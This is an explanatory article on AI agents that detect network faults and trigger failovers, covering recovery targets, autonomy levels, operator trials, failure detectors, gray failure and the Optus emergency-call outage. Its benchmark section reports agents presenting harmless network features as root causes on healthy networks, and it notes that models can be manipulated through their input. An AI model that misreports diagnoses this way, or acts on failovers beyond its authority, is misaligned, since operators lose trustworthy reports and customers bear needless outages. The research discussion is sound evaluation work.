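# AI agents that detect network faults and trigger disaster recovery: reliability, failure modes and limits on authority

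## What fault detection and disaster recovery involve, and where AI agents enter

Fault detection means noticing that a network or computing service has stopped behaving as it should. Disaster recovery is the set of prepared procedures for restoring a service after the loss of a site, a network or data. Phone companies, banks and cloud providers automated parts of both long ago, mostly with scripts and simple checks, and left the harder judgements to engineers on call. Some operators now hand part of that judgement to AI agents. An agent here means a language model connected to tools, which reads data about the system, chooses its next step and may act over many steps. An operator may limit the agent to summarising alarms for an engineer, or let it restart machines or move a service to other hardware, which is riskier because a mistake can turn a small fault into a large outage.

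### One outage from first symptom to failback

Suppose a company sells train tickets online, handling about 200 orders a minute from its primary data centre. A second data centre, the standby, holds the same software and a copy of the order database, which the company refreshes every five minutes. The standby normally serves no customers.

At 08:50 a storage unit at the primary site begins to fail. The first sign appears in the system's telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and request traces it reports about itself. Database queries that used to take 20 milliseconds now take 200, but nobody is watching the graph of query times. At 09:04 the storage unit stops completely, and order processing stops with it. Two minutes later the share of failed orders passes a manually set limit in the monitoring software, which alerts the engineer on duty. Several hundred more alerts follow, because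 every program that depends on the database now triggers its own.

She has to find the root cause, the fault behind all these symptoms. It could be failing storage, a software release that went out at 08:45, or a corrupted table in the database, and each needs a different response. If the release is to blame, she can undo it without moving to the standby. If the storage has failed, moving to the standby will work because it has its own storage. If the table is corrupt, the five-minute copying may already have carried the corruption to the standby, in which case moving there gains nothing.

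After twenty minutes she is fairly sure the storage is at fault. Someone must now decide whether to move to the other site. Staying means no sales at all, but moving loses every order placed since the last copy, and a botched move can leave both sites accepting orders that contradict each other (engineers call this split brain). She phones the manager who has the authority to decide, and they talk for five minutes.

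A failover moves a service to its standby system. The engineer follows a runbook, a written or scripted procedure for handling a known kind of incident. She blocks new orders at the primary site, makes the standby's database the one that accepts changes, starts the applications at the standby site and redirects customers' traffic there. This takes ten minutes. She spends three more checking that purchases work, since a site can look healthy from outside while every purchase fails. She buys a ticket, watches the error rate and confirms that the bank is accepting payments. By 09:44 the company is selling tickets again.

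Failback, the return to the primary site, comes days later, after a technician has replaced the storage unit. The company copies the new orders back to the primary site, waits until the two databases match and switches over at a quiet hour. Because both sites are working, it can avoid losing data by briefly pausing new orders while the last copy finishes.

### Two targets: how much data, how much time

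Companies set two recovery targets in advance. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent data that the company accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time it accepts the service being down after a disaster.

In the example, the last copy dates from 09:00 and the storage failed at 09:04, so four minutes of orders are lost, about 800 of them. A failure just before the 09:05 copy would have lost almost five minutes, or about 1,000 orders. If each copy takes a minute to reach the standby, a failure just before 09:06 would leave the company with nothing newer than 09:00, a loss of almost six minutes. A company that copies its data every five minutes therefore can't promise an RPO of five minutes.

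Suppose the same company has set an RTO of 15 minutes. The switch takes ten, which leaves five for noticing the fault, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and checking the result. In the example, those steps took people 30 of the outage's 40 minutes, so the company would miss its target by 25 minutes, and would miss it even if the switch were instantaneous. An agent might shorten those 30 minutes. It could not bring back the 800 orders; to lose fewer, the company would have to copy its data more often.

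The case for automation starts with those forty minutes. At 200 orders a minute, they add up to 8,000 tickets that customers could not buy, and on a phone network some of the calls lost in that time would be for ambulances. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for this work, describes an engineer who often spends hours on manual triage, working out first whether the problem is in hardware or software, then which layer and component it is in, and then which commands would show it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, attributes the strain on operations teams to more systems to query, faster change and more interruptions from alerts.

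TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, says in *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* (autonomous networks) that human error during changes causes the "overwhelming majority" of network outages, but it gives no figure. Some jobs are also too large to do by hand. T-Mobile's automated network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). That number comes from T-Mobile's own technology chief, who did not attribute the adjustments to a language model specifically.

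### Three kinds of automation

Fixed rules are the oldest kind. A typical example is a health check, in which a program sends every server a small test request every ten seconds and stops sending customers to any server that fails three times in a row. It always reacts after about thirty seconds, and an engineer can predict what it will do by reading the rule. Scripted runbooks work the same way. Rules fail in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. At the ticket company, a check that only tested whether the web server answered would have passed all morning, because the web server was fine. Dell makes a similar complaint about self-healing by "fixed, predefined rules", in an announcement that promotes its own alternative.

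Statistical anomaly detection replaces the manually set limit with one learned from past data. The software works out what is normal for a given hour and day of the week, then flags departures from it. It would have flagged query times of 200 milliseconds at 08:50, 15 minutes before the orders stopped. It produces a score or a forecast, but no plan. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* treats such models as sensors whose output feeds an agent, so an operator may well run all three kinds together.

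Language-model agents add the ability to use text, which matters in an incident because, as Bilal and colleagues point out, much of the context is in work orders, manuals, handover notes and the messages that programmers attach to their changes. At the ticket company, an agent could find the 08:45 release in the change log, read that it altered only the seat map, query the storage unit's error log, look up the runbook for storage loss and propose a failover with the steps in order. If the error log showed no faults, the agent could drop that theory and test another. Neither a health check nor an anomaly detector can do this. Bilal and colleagues sketch a similar sequence for a service that slows down after a software update, in which the agent fetches the recent changes, runs a few queries chosen to separate the possible causes, proposes a remedy, and then passes any change through checks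 and a gradual rollout that can reverse itself.

An agent lacks the repeatable behaviour and guaranteed response time of fixed rules. A language model normally picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so the same alert can lead to different queries, and sometimes different conclusions, each time it occurs. A small change in the wording of a log line can have the same effect. Response time varies because one incident may take four queries and another forty, and every step depends on a model that may be slow or, in a bad network outage, unreachable. The company can time its failover script and promise that it will finish within ten minutes, but for an open-ended investigation it can only set a deadline, after which a person or a fixed rule takes over.

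Bilal and colleagues list further failures of the new tools, including wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence and manipulation of the model through its input. They also caution against forgetting older methods, because software that follows a map of component dependencies can locate many faults with less computation, and an engineer can inspect its reasoning. NVIDIA's scheme is also fairly conservative. The agent should run the existing script when a problem matches a known one, and do open-ended research only when nothing matches.

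### TM Forum's levels of autonomy

The telecom industry measures its progress in automating networks on a six-level scale. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) splits the work of running a network into five activities and assigns each one, at each level, to people, the system or both. "Intent" in the last column means setting the goal.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
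|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

At Level 2, the ticket company's engineer would still decide on the failover and a script would carry it out. At Level 4, the system would diagnose the storage fault and move the service by itself, towards a goal that people had helped to set. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* warns that this does not mean a network without an operations team. Under TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management, the system repairs whatever it can reach remotely, but certain repairs still require manual review. The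 same blueprint gives the target for repair time as "XX minutes", presumably for each operator to fill in.

Below Level 5, a rating covers only selected scenarios, such as fault management in the radio network, so an operator can announce Level 4 while most of its network is at a lower level. The scale also shows only who does a job. TM Forum uses separate indicators to measure how often the job is done correctly.

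Surveys disagree about how autonomous operators' networks are. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, and TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network compares this with an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. The two findings can't both be right if the levels were measured the same way. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators report Level 4 and 22% of executives expect it within three years. Part of the problem is that operators largely grade themselves, and TM Forum has conceded that its assessment tool is too subjective.

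The scores are more useful for comparing kinds of work. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, written in collaboration with TM Forum, draws on assessments by 45 operators. Fault management averages 2.7. Network change management, which covers changes to equipment and configuration, averages 1.9, the lowest result that Bain singles out. A failover is a very large configuration change, so the scores suggest that operators have automated detecting and diagnosing faults further than acting on them. The scores are rough, though. Bain gives 3.7 as the average across tested uses in 2025, but more than half of all the assessments concern fault management and no category averages above 3.9, so the averages must cover different sets of assessments. TM Forum has validated around 40 of the assessments, from 13 operators. The highest fault-management score Bain cites is 4.0,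 for the internet-protocol networks of China Mobile's subsidiaries in Henan and Guangdong.

### What operators run in late 2026

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google's Gemini 2.5 model, has been in live service in Germany since November 2025. It manages the radio access network (RAN), the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. The system consists of several agents that work in sequence. One searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates how many people will attend. Another works out whether the nearby antennas can handle the crowd's traffic, and monitors the load on the day of the event. A third makes changes, for example by shifting network resources, and records them.

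*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI* (Geelen, 2026) reports that the agent took more than 100 automatic actions at Christmas markets in the first month. For the Carnival season in February 2026, it identified around 130 large events and parades, checked all 611 mobile sites serving them in advance, and adjusted the five that hit peak load. Intervening at fewer than one site in a hundred is roughly how one would want such a system to behave, but Deutsche Telekom has not said how many of the agent's interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. The company's speed claims have changed. In November it said that work that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes, and by February it said the time had fallen "from hours to around a minute".

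RAN Guardian adjusts the network for crowds, usually at events advertised in advance, and does not handle disaster recovery. A wrong adjustment would presumably slow mobile service near the event. Its planned successor, MINDR, is to cover the whole network, including the core systems that every call passes through. Deutsche Telekom's *MINDR* (2026) describes agents that check one another's theories about the root cause of a problem and then "recommend or initiate" a correction. Initiating a correction takes much more authority than recommending one. In February, Geelen said the first production releases would come later in 2026, and TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) qualified its account of the benefits with "If it works as promised". Tomás's *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (2026) reports that by October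 the company was aiming for increasingly autonomous networks while keeping human approval for critical changes.

The Australian operator Telstra has come closer to the ticket company's problem, but only in a trial. Telstra (2026) announced in March that an agent in a live telecom cloud had detected an unplanned infrastructure outage and moved critical network applications to healthy hardware in "just minutes compared with hours". This was a kind of failover between machines, but Telstra mentions no second site and reports no figures for lost data. It also doesn't make clear whether the hardware failed by itself or engineers caused the failure as a test. Telstra calls the exercise a proof of concept, while Dell, which supplied equipment, calls it a deployment.

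In the first phase of the trial, as Red Hat describes it, a language model only assisted the engineers by putting data from several suppliers' systems into one interface. In the second phase, Telstra let the system detect the fault, choose a remedy and apply it without waiting for a person. The agent selected the remedy and then triggered conventional scripted automation, which carried out the repair, checked permissions and logged every step. This split confines the unpredictable part to the choice of remedy and keeps the execution as repeatable as any other script, although a wrong choice would run just as smoothly as a right one.

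Elsewhere, most work is at an earlier stage. Most respondents to TM Forum's survey were still planning their use of generative and agentic AI. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon is extending an Ericsson control platform across the United States this year and will use it to test applications that detect anomalies in radio cells and explain their causes.

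None of the performance figures for these systems comes from an independent measurement, and nobody outside the companies appears to have checked them. China Mobile credits Level 4 operations with a 30% cut in average repair time, Telkomsel reported 6% from a trial in eastern Indonesia, and Deutsche Telekom claims more than 95% for managing large events, but the three companies measured different things. The research evidence is stronger but uneven. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change a configuration or run the whole loop alone.

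## Detecting a fault and avoiding false alarms

An agent starts diagnosing a fault only when something triggers it, usually an alarm from older monitoring software or a user's complaint. Either can be wrong. The health check on the ticket company's web server would have missed the storage fault. The same check might also raise a false alarm because of a bad cable in the monitoring system. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed faults but usually adds false alarms.

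### Heartbeats and timeouts

The simplest detectors rely on heartbeats, short messages that a machine sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If a second machine receives no heartbeat within a set period, the timeout, it treats the first as failed. Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*, part of the manual for a program that spreads data over several computers, gives an example with a heartbeat every 5 seconds and a timeout of 120 seconds. With those settings, a machine that crashed just after sending a heartbeat could go undetected for two of the 15 minutes that the ticket company has for the whole recovery.

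A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner, but it also wrongly reports more healthy machines as crashed when they are briefly busy or their messages are delayed. Better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely, because if messages can take any length of time, the monitoring machine can't tell whether a missing heartbeat is late or was never sent. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) connects this to a well-known impossibility result. In a network with no upper limit on delays, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines reaches agreement if even one of them might crash, since the others can't tell a crashed machine from a very slow one. Real networks have typical delays, so a judgment based on a timeout is usually right, but it is still a guess.

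A failover triggered by a wrong guess can do a lot of harm. Suppose the ticket company's primary database freezes for 40 seconds, the monitoring software declares it dead after 30, and the standby takes over. Ten seconds later the primary resumes and keeps accepting orders, so the company has split brain even though no hardware broke. This is why the engineer blocked new orders at the primary site before she opened the standby.

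For a week in April 2004, Hayashibara and colleagues had a computer in Switzerland send about ten heartbeats a second to a computer in Japan, more than 5.8 million in all. Neither machine failed, but about 0.4% of the heartbeats never arrived. The losses came in bursts, the longest of which lasted almost two minutes and lost 1,093 heartbeats in a row. With a thirty-second timeout, the computer in Japan would have wrongly declared the other one dead at least five times that week. Hazelcast's 120-second timeout would have been just long enough to outlast the longest burst.

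### The phi accrual failure detector

A fixed timeout gives a yes or a no. The phi accrual failure detector, which Hayashibara and colleagues designed, gives a number that grows as the silence lengthens. It keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats (1,000 of them in most of the tests) and works out the average gap between them and how much the gaps vary. From these it estimates P_later(t), the probability that the next heartbeat of a working machine comes more than t seconds after the last one. The suspicion level is then

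φ(t_now) = −log₁₀ P_later(t_now − T_last)

where t_now is the present time and T_last is when the latest heartbeat arrived. The method assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, so P_later(t) = 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the share of gaps that the curve puts at t or below. Each extra point of φ stands for a silence that is ten times less likely.

Suppose heartbeats arrive every second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. After 1.2 seconds of silence φ is 1.6, after 1.3 seconds it is 2.9, and after 1.5 seconds it is 6.5. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation rises to 0.3 seconds, the same 1.5 seconds of silence gives a φ of only 1.3. The detector therefore waits longer before reporting a fault on an erratic network, without anyone having to reset a timeout.

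Different programs can also act at different values of φ, and minor, reversible steps can be taken at lower values. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a computer that assigns jobs to other machines. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent machine, at a moderate φ it gives that machine's unfinished jobs to another, and at a high φ it removes the machine from its list. The ticket company could likewise page an engineer at one value and consider a failover only at a much higher one.

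Hayashibara and colleagues put the chance of a mistaken suspicion at about 10% for a φ threshold of 1, 1% for a threshold of 2 and 0.1% for a threshold of 3. These percentages are the share of a healthy machine's heartbeats that would arrive late enough to cross the threshold. They are easy to misread as the probability that a machine which has gone silent is healthy. At one heartbeat a second, a threshold of 3 would produce about 86 mistaken suspicions of a healthy machine a day.

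The bell curve is a further weakness because it describes small delays but does not account for lost messages. In the Swiss–Japanese data, the rate of wrong suspicions fell sharply again between thresholds of 8 and 12, where single lost heartbeats stopped triggering the detector. The formula implies one error in 100 million heartbeats at a threshold of 8, so almost no errors should have remained at that threshold over that week. High values of φ are useful for ranking silences but are not reliable as literal probabilities. Higher thresholds also slow detection, and the average detection time rose steeply above 10 or 11.

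Apache Pekko, a toolkit for programs that run across many machines, still uses phi accrual failure detection, with one heartbeat a second by default, according to its *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*. The University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* reports that the Cassandra database detects failures in 10 to 15 seconds at a threshold of 5.

### Gray failure

Even a perfect heartbeat detector shows only that the part of the machine that sends heartbeats is working. If the part that serves customers hangs and the heartbeat program does not, the detector reports a healthy machine while every request fails. Engineers call this gray failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, define it as a state in which at least one of the programs or people using a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitoring reports it healthy. Automatic repair does not start,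 because the repair software relies on that monitoring.

The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, say from experience with its Azure cloud that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, though they give no count. In one kind of incident, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The monitoring software still received the machine's heartbeats because they travelled through a local channel inside the host computer, not over the broken connection. The fault went unaddressed until a customer complained. A later conference talk with the same title, *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), still attributed Azure's major breakdowns mainly to subtle faults of this kind.

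A gray failure often starts small and becomes a complete failure. The ticket company's storage unit had 14 minutes of slow queries before it stopped, and that was the least disruptive time to act.

When a network switch dies, traffic moves to the others, but a switch that silently drops a few packets keeps its share of the traffic. If a request has to reach m servers through a network with n central switches, the chance that it passes through one particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. For 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7%, so nearly every request will pass through the faulty switch. Adding spare switches can make matters worse, because there are then more that can develop this fault.

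Automatic repair can also make a gray failure worse if it responds to the wrong symptom. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that distributes data. The software kept sending the server more data until it crashed, and it was still full when it restarted. After this had happened several times, a failure detector detected the repeated restarts and took the server out of service, without any information about why it kept crashing. That left less space on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way until the problem spread through the system.

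Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health at once, sending test traffic that resembles customer use, and combining reports from many machines, since each observes only part of the system. These measures don't close the gap completely, because a cloud provider can't watch its service as every customer uses it, and heavy testing adds load to a system that is already struggling. Language models might help because they can read complaints, which are often the first evidence of a gray failure. But complaints are also unreliable, and attackers can falsify them.

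### Why most disaster alarms are false

Disasters are rare and checks are frequent, so most alarms from even a very accurate check can be false. Suppose the ticket company runs a check every minute to decide whether it has lost the primary site. The check raises an alarm 99% of the time when the site is lost, and once in 10,000 checks when the site is fine. The company has four real disasters a year, which is unusually many.

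A year has 525,600 minutes. For simplicity, count each disaster as a single check.

- Real alarms: 4 × 0.99 = 3.96
- False alarms: 525,596 × 0.0001 ≈ 52.6
- Share of alarms that are real: 3.96 ÷ (3.96 + 52.6) ≈ 7%

There are about 53 false alarms a year and 4 true ones. If every alarm triggered a failover, the company would needlessly move its whole business to the other site about once a week. With one disaster a year instead of four, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

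Improving detection from 99% to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real at 7%. Reducing false alarms would raise that share, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 133,000 checks for even half of the alarms to be real. Whether half is good enough depends on how much harm a needless failover does compared with a missed disaster.

The company could reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row before acting. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of two consecutive false alarms is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million, which amounts to one false alarm in about 190 years. The second check would add a minute's delay, but the system would still catch 98% of disasters, and more than 99% of its alarms would be real.

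Errors are rarely that independent. Suppose one false alarm in five has a lasting cause, such as an expired password in the monitoring software or a broken link between the monitor and the site. The second check then fails for the same reason as the first, and a third check through the same broken link would add almost nothing. After two checks, between ten and eleven false alarms a year remain, along with 3.9 real ones, so only 27% of alarms are correct.

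The heartbeats from Switzerland tended to be lost in bursts. The five longest bursts account for about 15% of all the lost heartbeats, and the longest could have made two checks a minute apart both fail. If each heartbeat had been lost independently with a probability of 0.4%, even ten losses in a row would have been extremely unlikely.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. The company could test the site from another city over another provider's network, or try to buy a ticket. Likewise, two copies of one language model that read the same telemetry share both the data and the model's tendencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checks.

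### Testing agents on healthy networks

An agent could provide that different route by investigating the network after each alarm or complaint and deciding whether anything is wrong. This would help only if the agent could conclude that nothing is wrong. Earlier tests of network troubleshooting always included a fault, so researchers learned little from them about this ability. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it in *FaulT-Bench*, published in August.

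The benchmark has 200 scenarios on eight small networks of 4 to 32 devices each. The networks are emulated by running real routing software in containers on one workstation. In each scenario, an agent receives a written trouble ticket and an outline of the network. In 80 scenarios, the ticket accurately describes a real fault. In 24 it identifies the wrong device as faulty, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. In the remaining 72, the network is healthy and the ticket is mistaken. One such ticket wrongly reports that an office's gateway, the router that connects it to the rest of the network, "drops out for a few seconds at random".

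Tseng and colleagues tested three agents. SADE, which most of the same team had built earlier, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and includes written playbooks for families of faults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the same model without the playbooks. ReAct, a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. All three had the same 22 diagnostic tools and a limit of 20 turns. Each agent went through all 200 scenarios three times, for a total of 1,800 runs. In each run, the agent had to state whether a fault existed, where it was, what caused it and how to repair it. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, graded the answers.

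The agents did well when there was a real fault. Their average score, on a 0-to-1 scale that mostly rewards a correct diagnosis, was 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A stopped program or a missing route leaves evidence that the agents could find even when the ticket was wrong.

On healthy networks the average fell to 0.82. SADE reported a fault that did not exist in 24% of the runs it answered (51 of 210), ReAct in 16% (33 of 209) and Claude Code in 11% (21 of 198). Claude Code's lead over ReAct nearly disappears when unanswered runs are included, because Claude Code ran out of turns without answering more often. Across all runs, Claude Code correctly reported no fault 82% of the time, ReAct 81% and SADE 74%.

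In the logs, the agents usually disproved the complaint, then kept looking until they found some real but harmless feature of the network and presented it as the root cause. Tseng and colleagues call this over-diagnosis and attribute it to the agents' lack of "a criterion for concluding, with evidence, that no fault exists". The results for SADE, their own agent, fit this explanation. On healthy networks, it had the best-supported reasoning of the three agents but also the most false diagnoses, perhaps because its playbooks gave it more places to look.

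The wording of the ticket mattered more than the choice of agent. The team rewrote the 72 mistaken tickets in five other styles, left the networks unchanged and ran each version twice with each agent. The table gives the share of answered runs in which each agent reported a fault on a healthy network, for the original wording and four of the five rewrites.

| Style of ticket | SADE | ReAct | Claude Code |
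|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause (original) | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Non-technical, apologetic, offers no cause | 32% | 39% | 20% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 32% | 51% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no addresses or device names | 34% | 45% | 74% |

Claude Code also failed to answer 49% of the tickets in the last row. It correctly reported that the network had no fault in about 13% of all its runs there, while SADE, the worst agent on the original tickets, did so in about 61%. An operator who chose between the two based on well-written tickets would have picked the wrong one for a helpdesk that receives mostly vague tickets.

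A confident wrong claim did little harm in this test, although other research has found that language models tend to defer to confident users. Tseng and colleagues argue that an agent can check a definite claim against the network and reject it, but can't do this with a vague one. That seems plausible, but the version that removed the reporter's certainty also removed the request for a specific repair, so either change could explain part of the effect. Removing both lowered the average score by 0.18, more than the 0.14 lost by then deleting every address and device name.

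Suppose, roughly, that the ticket company used one of these agents to screen its 57 alarms a year, that the agent never dismissed a real disaster, and that its error rate was the same for monitoring alarms as for well-written tickets. At SADE's 24% error rate, about 13 of the 53 false alarms would get through, and 24% of the remaining alarms would be real. At Claude Code's 11%, about 40% would be real. Both are much better than the 7% without screening, but still too low to justify moving a business to another city without further checks. The agents may also be too slow. A run took about six minutes on average, though that may include some time setting up the network, and the ticket company has five minutes for everything except the switch itself.

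Tseng and colleagues acknowledge limits in the benchmark. They wrote the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, used a language model for grading, and tested a small sample of three agents under one turn limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than the ones tested. Scores also varied between attempts. In 8% of agent-scenario pairs, the score changed by at least half the scale from one pass to another.

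A more awkward problem is that an agent that learned to dismiss every complaint it couldn't reproduce would do well on the benchmark's 72 scenarios but miss intermittent gray failures. If a user says that a gateway drops out at random for a few seconds, a few minutes of clean measurements can't prove that it doesn't. A careful engineer might reply that everything looks fine now and leave a monitor running, but the benchmark requires a yes or a no. "No" is correct because the designers know that the network is healthy, which an operator never knows.

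### The Optus emergency-call outage

In September 2025 engineers dismissed a real warning. Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network, for Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom operator. The first fifteen upgrades went well, but at about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September an engineer isolated the sixteenth firewall without first diverting its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls to 000, known as Triple Zero.

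During an Optus outage lasting almost 14 hours, about 75% of emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales failed, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), which summarises and criticises the independent review Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that two deaths were related to unconnected calls. The federal communications department, DITRDCSA, had earlier linked three deaths to the outage in its *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary inquiry.

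This was a gray failure in a national network. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said two days later that ordinary calls were connecting and that national call volumes had raised no concern. He also said that Optus did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through, as iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports. Schott's review found that Optus combined its emergency call figures for the whole country, so a collapse in a few regions did not show in the total.

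Telstra, which answers the emergency calls, could not detect the outage from its own call data either. It told the inquiry that 66 of the 605 affected phone numbers had reached it through another company's network. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, Telstra could not distinguish 66 extra calls over 14 hours from normal variation, and its dashboards showed no unusual drop in calls from Optus.

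According to the review, alerts went off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade, although Rue had said at first that no alarms had shown that emergency calls were failing. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the network after the upgrade also did not notice that more calls were failing.

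The review calls it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because they relate to work in progress. Surfing Complexity objects that this is hindsight, since alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous and the review did not find out how these looked at the time. The objection is partly fair. Suppose one firewall upgrade in a hundred breaks something and sets off an alarm, and one in five harmless upgrades sets off an alarm too. An engineer who assumes that an alarm during an upgrade is false will then be right about 95% of the time. But being wrong 5% of the time is a lot when people's lives depend on the calls. An emergency test call from one of the affected regions could have shown the fault within minutes.

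Better detection would almost certainly have shortened the outage. Critical Comms' *Optus under investigation following Triple Zero failure* reports that Optus learned how serious the fault was from a customer at about 1:30 p.m. and from South Australia Police at 1:50 p.m. It restored emergency calls by stopping the upgrade, and by 2:52 p.m. it had told the communications department that the problem was over. The fault had lasted 13 hours before Optus understood how serious it was, and the repair took little more than an hour. Calls came from an average of over 40 affected phone numbers an hour, presumably fewer at night, and most of the calls failed. Regional monitoring of the failure rate should have detected the problem long before lunchtime.

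It would also have given Optus a better idea of the scale. At 2:52 p.m. the company told the department that the fault might have affected up to 10 calls. The department learned the full extent at about 3:30 p.m. the next day.

It is less clear that an AI agent would have done better than the engineers. An agent with access to the change records would have found the firewall upgrade at once, and might have accepted it as a harmless explanation, as Nokia did. It might equally have noticed that the procedure never diverted the traffic, which three human reviewers had missed. FaulT-Bench can't settle the question because it tests whether agents invent faults in healthy networks, not whether they dismiss real faults when a harmless explanation is available. Either an agent or an engineer would have benefited from a rule that nobody may close an alert during work on emergency-call equipment until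 a test call has gone through.

In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the rules on emergency calls (ACMA, 2026). Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, and the court has yet to rule. Optus had already paid more than A$12 million over an earlier outage in November 2023. By May 2026, according to iTnews' *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in Optus*, the company had introduced more automated test calls and a team that monitors emergency calls. It had also given customer service staff a direct line to that team, so that a report like the one at 1:30 p.m. would reach someone who could act on it.

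## Finding the cause

The ticket company's engineer had three possible causes to consider, and each needed a different response. Researchers usually split finding the cause into two tasks. Localisation identifies the device or program at fault, and root-cause analysis also identifies what is wrong with it. Recovery often needs both. If the engineer knew only that the database was at fault, she would not know whether moving to the standby would help.

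### The diagnostic loop

Engineers rarely work out a difficult fault from the first alert. *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management*, a 2023 proposal by Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, draws on interviews with experienced on-call engineers and describes diagnosis as a loop. The engineer forms a hypothesis small enough to test, queries a tool, reads the result, and then revises or drops the hypothesis. Agents follow much the same loop.

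Say the ticket company's web servers suddenly can't reach its payment server, which sits in another part of the same data centre. The payment server is fine, but a router on the way has lost a route, the entry in its table that tells it where to send packets for a given range of addresses. It therefore discards everything meant for the payment server. An agent that receives the alert "payments failing" might work like this:

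1. It guesses that the payment program has crashed, lists the programs running on the payment server and finds this one running normally.
2. It now suspects the network and sends test packets from a web server to the payment server. None come back.
3. It traces the path one device at a time. The first and second routers reply and nothing after them does, so the trouble is at the second router or just beyond it.
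4. A broken cable and a missing route would both look like this. The agent checks the port that leads onwards, which works, and then reads the routing table, which has no entry for the payment server's addresses.
5. It compares the table with last night's saved copy, which does have the entry, and finds in the change log that somebody deleted the line this morning.

The agent can now stop investigating. It has found that the entry is missing and ruled out the cable, and the missing entry explains the failed payments. Putting one line back will fix the problem, so the business doesn't need to move to another site.

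The model reaches the network only through a surrounding program. It writes the name of a tool and its settings, and the program runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads before its next step. That text grows with every query, and mistakes stay in it. Hamadanian and colleagues warn that one irrelevant early hypothesis can mislead a model for a long time.

An incident at Google shows why one guess from the alert is not enough. Google had two long-distance networks, B2 and B4. During an upgrade, a temporary inconsistency in the configuration caused the traffic-control software to wrongly treat B4 as failed. The software moved all of B4's traffic to B2, which overloaded and dropped packets. A model that had to name a cause from the dropped packets alone would probably name a broken switch or a surge in customer traffic. An agent that could run queries would find B2 full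 and B4 empty. Neither cause explains an empty B4, so the agent would have a reason to keep investigating.

### Where the loop breaks

The agent in the payment example succeeded because every device responded. If the company had not collected routing tables, the agent could not have told a missing route from a faulty router. Missing data can also be a clue, though agents sometimes overlook it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, a test on recorded cloud faults, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) read failed runs and found agents that treated a lack of logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence.

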